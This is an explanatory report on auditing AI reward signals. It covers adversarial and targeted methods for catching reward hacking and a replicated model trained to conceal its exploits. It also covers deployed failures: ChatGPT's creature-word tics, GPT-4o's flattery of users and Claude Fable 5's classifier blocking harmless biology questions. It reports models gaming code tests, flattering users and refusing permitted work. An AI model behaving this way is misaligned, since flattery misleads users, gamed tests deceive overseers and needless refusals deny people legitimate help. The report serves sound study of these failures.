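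Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data. When asked to continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour, the original model revealed information about the errors in 11.4% of attempts. For the replication, the rate was close to zero after the model was trained in concealment.

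An autoencoder that was not trained on the new model's data still provided a possible clue. One of its features became active when the model exploited an error, for example by adding a film recommendation or quoting a country's population in brackets, and also responded to the artificial documents. But Sheshadri and colleagues already knew what they were looking for when they picked this feature from the 20 most active. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical text such as chemistry. The researchers did not run a blind game, so it is unclear whether a team without that knowledge would have recognised the feature's importance.

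### Checking answers during training

If auditors wait until training ends to look for exploits, the policy may already have settled on a single one. Two methods from 2026 look for exploits during training.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two networks against each other. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's final activations and estimates the probability A that an answer got its score without exploiting a flaw in the reward model. The Hacker loses reward when A is low, so it has to find exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor then trains on those exploits.

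The Auditor's examples of honest answers are ones that people preferred. Its examples of exploits are Hacker answers that score above the preferred answer but whose activations differ from those of the rejected answer in an unusual direction. After the game, a new policy trains on

score × A^γ

where γ sets how severe the reduction is. With γ = 2, a score of 4 becomes 3.24 if A is 0.9, but 0.16 if A is 0.2. These are the results for a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B:

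| Training | Gave in to a user's disagreement | Average length (tokens) | Code that gamed its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None against the reward model | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The improvement came with almost no loss of usefulness. The helpfulness score was 78.6, compared with 79.2 under ordinary training, and the share of programs that worked was slightly higher. Gaming the tests was still almost five times as common as before training.

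Among answers with high scores, honest ones and exploits had nearly the same average score (0.91 and 0.89), but the Auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's activations therefore contain information about exploitation that its score leaves out. The Auditor still misjudged 4% to 9% of answers of each kind. An Auditor trained on flattery also recognised length exploits fairly well, and vice versa (AUC of at least 0.75), but transfer to or from code was weak (0.55 to 0.62).

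The method misses exploits that the preference data favor. If people preferred flattering answers, for example, flattery lies in the usual direction and is not flagged, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also needs positive scores. Multiplying a score of −4 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.16, rewarding the exploit. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a developer has to make sure the scores are positive before applying the formula.

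*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger check in place of a second network. The regular scorer is a program that tests code, and a policy can cheat it, for instance by writing its own test function. The stronger check can reliably expose the cheating but takes more resources to run, so the problem is choosing which answers to use it on.

The answer depends on the training algorithm, GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group of K answers of which k pass the cheap test, the push towards each passing answer is

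√((K − 1)(K − k)/(K·k))

When a group of answers is marked pass or fail, a passing answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's sample standard deviation. For 16 answers, this is 3.75 if only one passes, 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if twelve do. An answer that cheats undetected gets the largest advantage when few others in its group pass, so Li and colleagues check the groups with the fewest passes first.

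The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a passing answer earns 3.5 and a failing one 0.5. If every pass in a group is a cheat and each one drops to 0.5 when caught, all the answers have the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead give caught cheats −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as a pass is above it, so training discourages the cheats exactly as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged them.

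They started from a policy that cheated in about a quarter of its answers to programming problems, and targeted their checks at about a third of the passing answers. Cheating almost disappeared within ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order with the same penalty, 36% to 52% of answers were still cheats at the end, compared with 53% without any checks. Targeted checking also used about half as many checks as random checking, because there was less to check as cheating declined. In a second environment, it came within about two points of the accuracy achieved by checking every passing answer, with 28% of the checks.

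Checking a tenth of the passing answers was not enough and left cheating at 40% to 45%, but checking a fifth was enough. Li and colleagues also assume that the strong check is always right. A policy could learn to exploit its mistakes too, and no program can judge essays or medical advice with certainty. The strong check was easy to run in both of their environments, so they have not yet shown that the method works where such checks are scarce.

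Each caught cheat is also a labelled example of a fault in the scorer, collected where the fault affects training. But the targeted checks don't give a fair estimate of how common the fault is. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of them found a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% of random checks.

### What a single policy misses

A policy reveals only the flaws that its own answers exploit, and one large flaw can hide the others. Once a policy gets the maximum score by using a stock phrase, training no longer rewards it for trying anything else, so its answers don't show whether the judge also favours long or flattering ones. A developer who fixes the first flaw has to optimise again to find the next. The habits a policy learns also depend on where it started, as the table of four starting policies shows, so finding no flaws with one policy is weak evidence that another would find none.

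Auditing with several policies helps but takes more compute. The length-penalty experiment took twelve training runs to study one repair of one reward model with one small policy. Best-of-N lets an auditor test many more starting policies, so it makes sense to use it widely and save full training for the policy the developer means to deploy. Neither method replaces a deliberate search for bad inputs, which can find answers that no policy would write by itself.

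A habit that appears during training may come from the starting model, the choice of prompts or the training algorithm rather than from the scorer. A run without the suspected cause, like the one with λ = 0, helps rule these out. A paired test can then show whether the scorer rewards the habit.

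## Failures found after deployment

Some faults in scorers get past every test and show up only when people use the product. Developers occasionally investigate such a failure and publish their findings. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, two scorers changed how ChatGPT wrote and one kept users of Claude Fable 5 from getting answers about biology.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

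With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures in its responses. A second investigation found that "Nerdy", a personality users could choose in ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did.

OpenAI suspected the training because the model's mentions of goblins had increased from one release to the next. Otherwise, the Nerdy personality's instructions could have fully explained them, since they told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, compared answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score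 answers containing either word higher than those without.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, not answers, so it doesn't mean that a goblin raised the score of three answers in four. A dataset counts the same whether the creatures had a tiny advantage in it or a huge one. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favour the creatures about once in 75 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

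The comparison is less controlled than a paired test, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful overall, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers would show whether the word itself raised the score, but OpenAI reports no such test. It later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, which suggests that the reward favoured a style more than any one word. If so, the same reward could still produce another habit after mentions of goblins were deleted from the training data.

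### How the goblins spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, yet a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. This can happen because training adjusts a single set of weights that the model uses for every prompt.

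The habit could also spread through training data. Developers reuse some of a model's own answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected examples. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training makes the model more likely to mention them, and it then writes more such examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The copied habit can outlast the reward that started it, so an auditor who checks only a new model's scorers may not find the cause.

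OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that had encouraged these mentions and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions. The instruction doesn't change the model itself, and OpenAI published a command that lets users restore the behavior.

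The evidence that the reward caused the goblin mentions is strong but circumstantial. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 because OpenAI withdrew the personality and its instructions, so the drop isn't evidence about the reward. Training the same model with and without the reward would give stronger evidence, but OpenAI doesn't report doing that. If a later model didn't mention goblins, that wouldn't show the reward was the cause either, because OpenAI also filtered the training data when it removed the reward.

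### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because of a more serious habit. The new version, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

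OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the previous version back by April 29 and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

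A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI rates each answer with several reward signals, each weighted differently. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

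(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

The non-flattering response leads by 0.1 at w = 0.3 but trails by 0.2 at w = 0.4, so the policy learns to flatter after the increase, although neither scorer has changed. An auditor who tested each scorer separately would find the same biases before and after the increase, and would need the weights to predict the result. OpenAI has not given the real weights in either account.

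OpenAI had made a similar mistake in its own testing. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

The finished update also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users. But the A/B test wasn't an independent check on the new reward signal. One of the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and testing.

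No test before release measured sycophancy directly. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good figures and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The return to the old version is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but not that the thumbs signal did. To isolate that signal's effect, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without it and measure flattery again. OpenAI doesn't report doing this, and it hedges its explanation accordingly.

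Most of the promised changes concern the review before a launch. OpenAI said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy
- let problems with personality, deception or reliability block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account includes a measurement of flattery before or after the rollback, so outsiders have no baseline for judging later versions. The rubric that Sodhi and colleagues extracted for ordinary users suggests that people often like being agreed with, so the underlying difficulty remains.

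### A classifier that blocked almost all biology

Anthropic knew about the fault in Claude Fable 5's classifier before it launched the model on June 9, 2026. The classifier sent almost every biology question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company prioritized wide coverage over precision to launch sooner. Anthropic had judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but it was much less sure of this than with earlier models.

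Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all safeguards and all users. A biology student would often trigger the biology classifier, even though a programmer might never do so.

Complaints came quickly, and The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) the day after the launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

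Companies that test AI models ran into the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from one tester, Vals AI. In Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 55.56% when refusals counted as failures and 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. The safeguards must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, the share that Opus 4.8 went on to answer correctly. Exam questions like these are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so nearly all of those blocks were probably false alarms.

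Fable 5 was offline from June 12 to July 1 because of US export controls. During the summer, Anthropic asked internal and outside experts to comment on the classifier's new rules, and built new training examples from those rules. The retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model takes over, by about 85%, a drop Anthropic announced in August.

### What the 85% leaves out

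The figure counts all biology fallbacks, whether or not the classifier was right to trigger. Because few requests are harmful, the total depends almost entirely on how the classifier treats harmless ones. Suppose that the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, of which 10 were harmful:

| | Old classifier | New classifier, good outcome | New classifier, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 990 | 140 | 150 |
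| Harmful requests blocked | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

Fallbacks drop by 85% whether the new classifier still catches every harmful request that the old one caught or misses all of them.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content. It doesn't give a rate, so "generally" could mean 90% or 99.9%.

The company has disclosed more about other classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its first classifiers of this type reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Reporting both figures lets readers weigh the added protection against the extra refusals.

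Missed harm is especially important here because the August update narrowed the biology classifier's "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a margin for its cybersecurity classifiers, which deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Narrowing the margin let more harmful requests through unless the classifier itself improved. Anthropic says it did, but a developer could also cut fallbacks by 85% just by raising the threshold for flagging.

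The 85% figure also doesn't measure how many harmless questions the classifier still blocks. Anthropic acknowledges that some false alarms remain, and Constantin quotes an observer who joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't say how babies are made. Professional biologists still lacked full access after the update. The next version, Fable 5.1, launched on September 1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Vetted life scientists can apply to a separate programme with looser safeguards.

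### A safeguard that users could not see

Users of Anthropic's apps could at least see when the biology classifier had triggered. Fable 5 launched with a different safeguard that didn't tell users when it triggered. It covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them.

Willison (2026), a blog post, preserves the passage of the original system card that described it. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would make the model less effective, for example by altering the prompt, changing its internal activations or adjusting a small part of its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A user could therefore mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could give.

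Researchers objected within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. The system card's list of changes for June 11 records the replacement safeguard, which openly passes such requests to an Opus model.

An outsider can't audit a hidden verdict because they can't compare it with the correct one. If a biology student asks how vaccines work and sees a safeguard notice, the student knows the input and the verdict, and has good reason to think the verdict is wrong. A hidden safeguard leaves only a poor answer, which a model might also give without a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard lowers the success rate on a programming task from 80% to 60%. One failure wouldn't show that the safeguard was responsible, because the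 model fails a fifth of the time without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 80 attempts with the safeguard active and another 80 without it.

The auditor would struggle to get either set. With 0.03% of traffic affected, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about three affected ones, and nothing would mark them. To collect attempts made without the safeguard, the auditor would need a version of the model that lacks it, which Anthropic didn't offer to the public. Affected users would have had no reason to complain about a classifier. Outsiders learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page document.

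Even a visible verdict can be hard to collect. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a switch from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had graded. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 took over. Combining the two sets of results would have understated what Fable 5 could do.

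### Case reports as evidence

These cases reveal causes that an experiment on a single scorer would probably miss. The goblins spread to prompts where the reward for them never applied, and the flattery seems to have come from several changes that had each passed their own tests. Both failures depended on how a company combined its scorers, reused its data and decided what to launch. They also had real consequences, which shows that such faults matter outside a laboratory.

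But a failure is reported only if somebody notices it. The word "goblin" is rare in ordinary answers, so it is easy to notice and count. If the Nerdy reward had made answers slightly overconfident, no single word would have revealed the problem. These three reported failures can't be used to estimate how often scorers fail, because the number of unnoticed failures is unknown.

A safety classifier's false alarms are easier to notice than its misses. People complain when a classifier blocks a harmless question, but someone who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it. A developer who relies on complaints will hear mostly about false alarms, and may loosen the classifier without learning what it now misses.

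The developer also decides how much to disclose. In its first account of the flattery, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' unease. Willison (2025) criticised this account as "relatively thin" and compared the second, published days later, to a good report on a computer outage. The second account's admission that OpenAI launched the model despite its own testers' doubts is more credible because a company has little to gain by inventing something so unflattering.

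Outsiders could confirm the failures in all three cases, but only the developers could examine the causes. Users saw the flattery and the references to goblins, and independent testers counted Fable 5's refusals. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the 76.2% figure without the company's reward scores and training answers.

Outside auditors can in principle measure how much harmful content a safeguard misses, as the audit of commercial moderation services showed for hate speech. For biology, they would need realistic dangerous requests and permission to send them, and government testers may be able to get both. Anthropic says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic published no miss rate, and it reports no comparable outside test of the August biology update.
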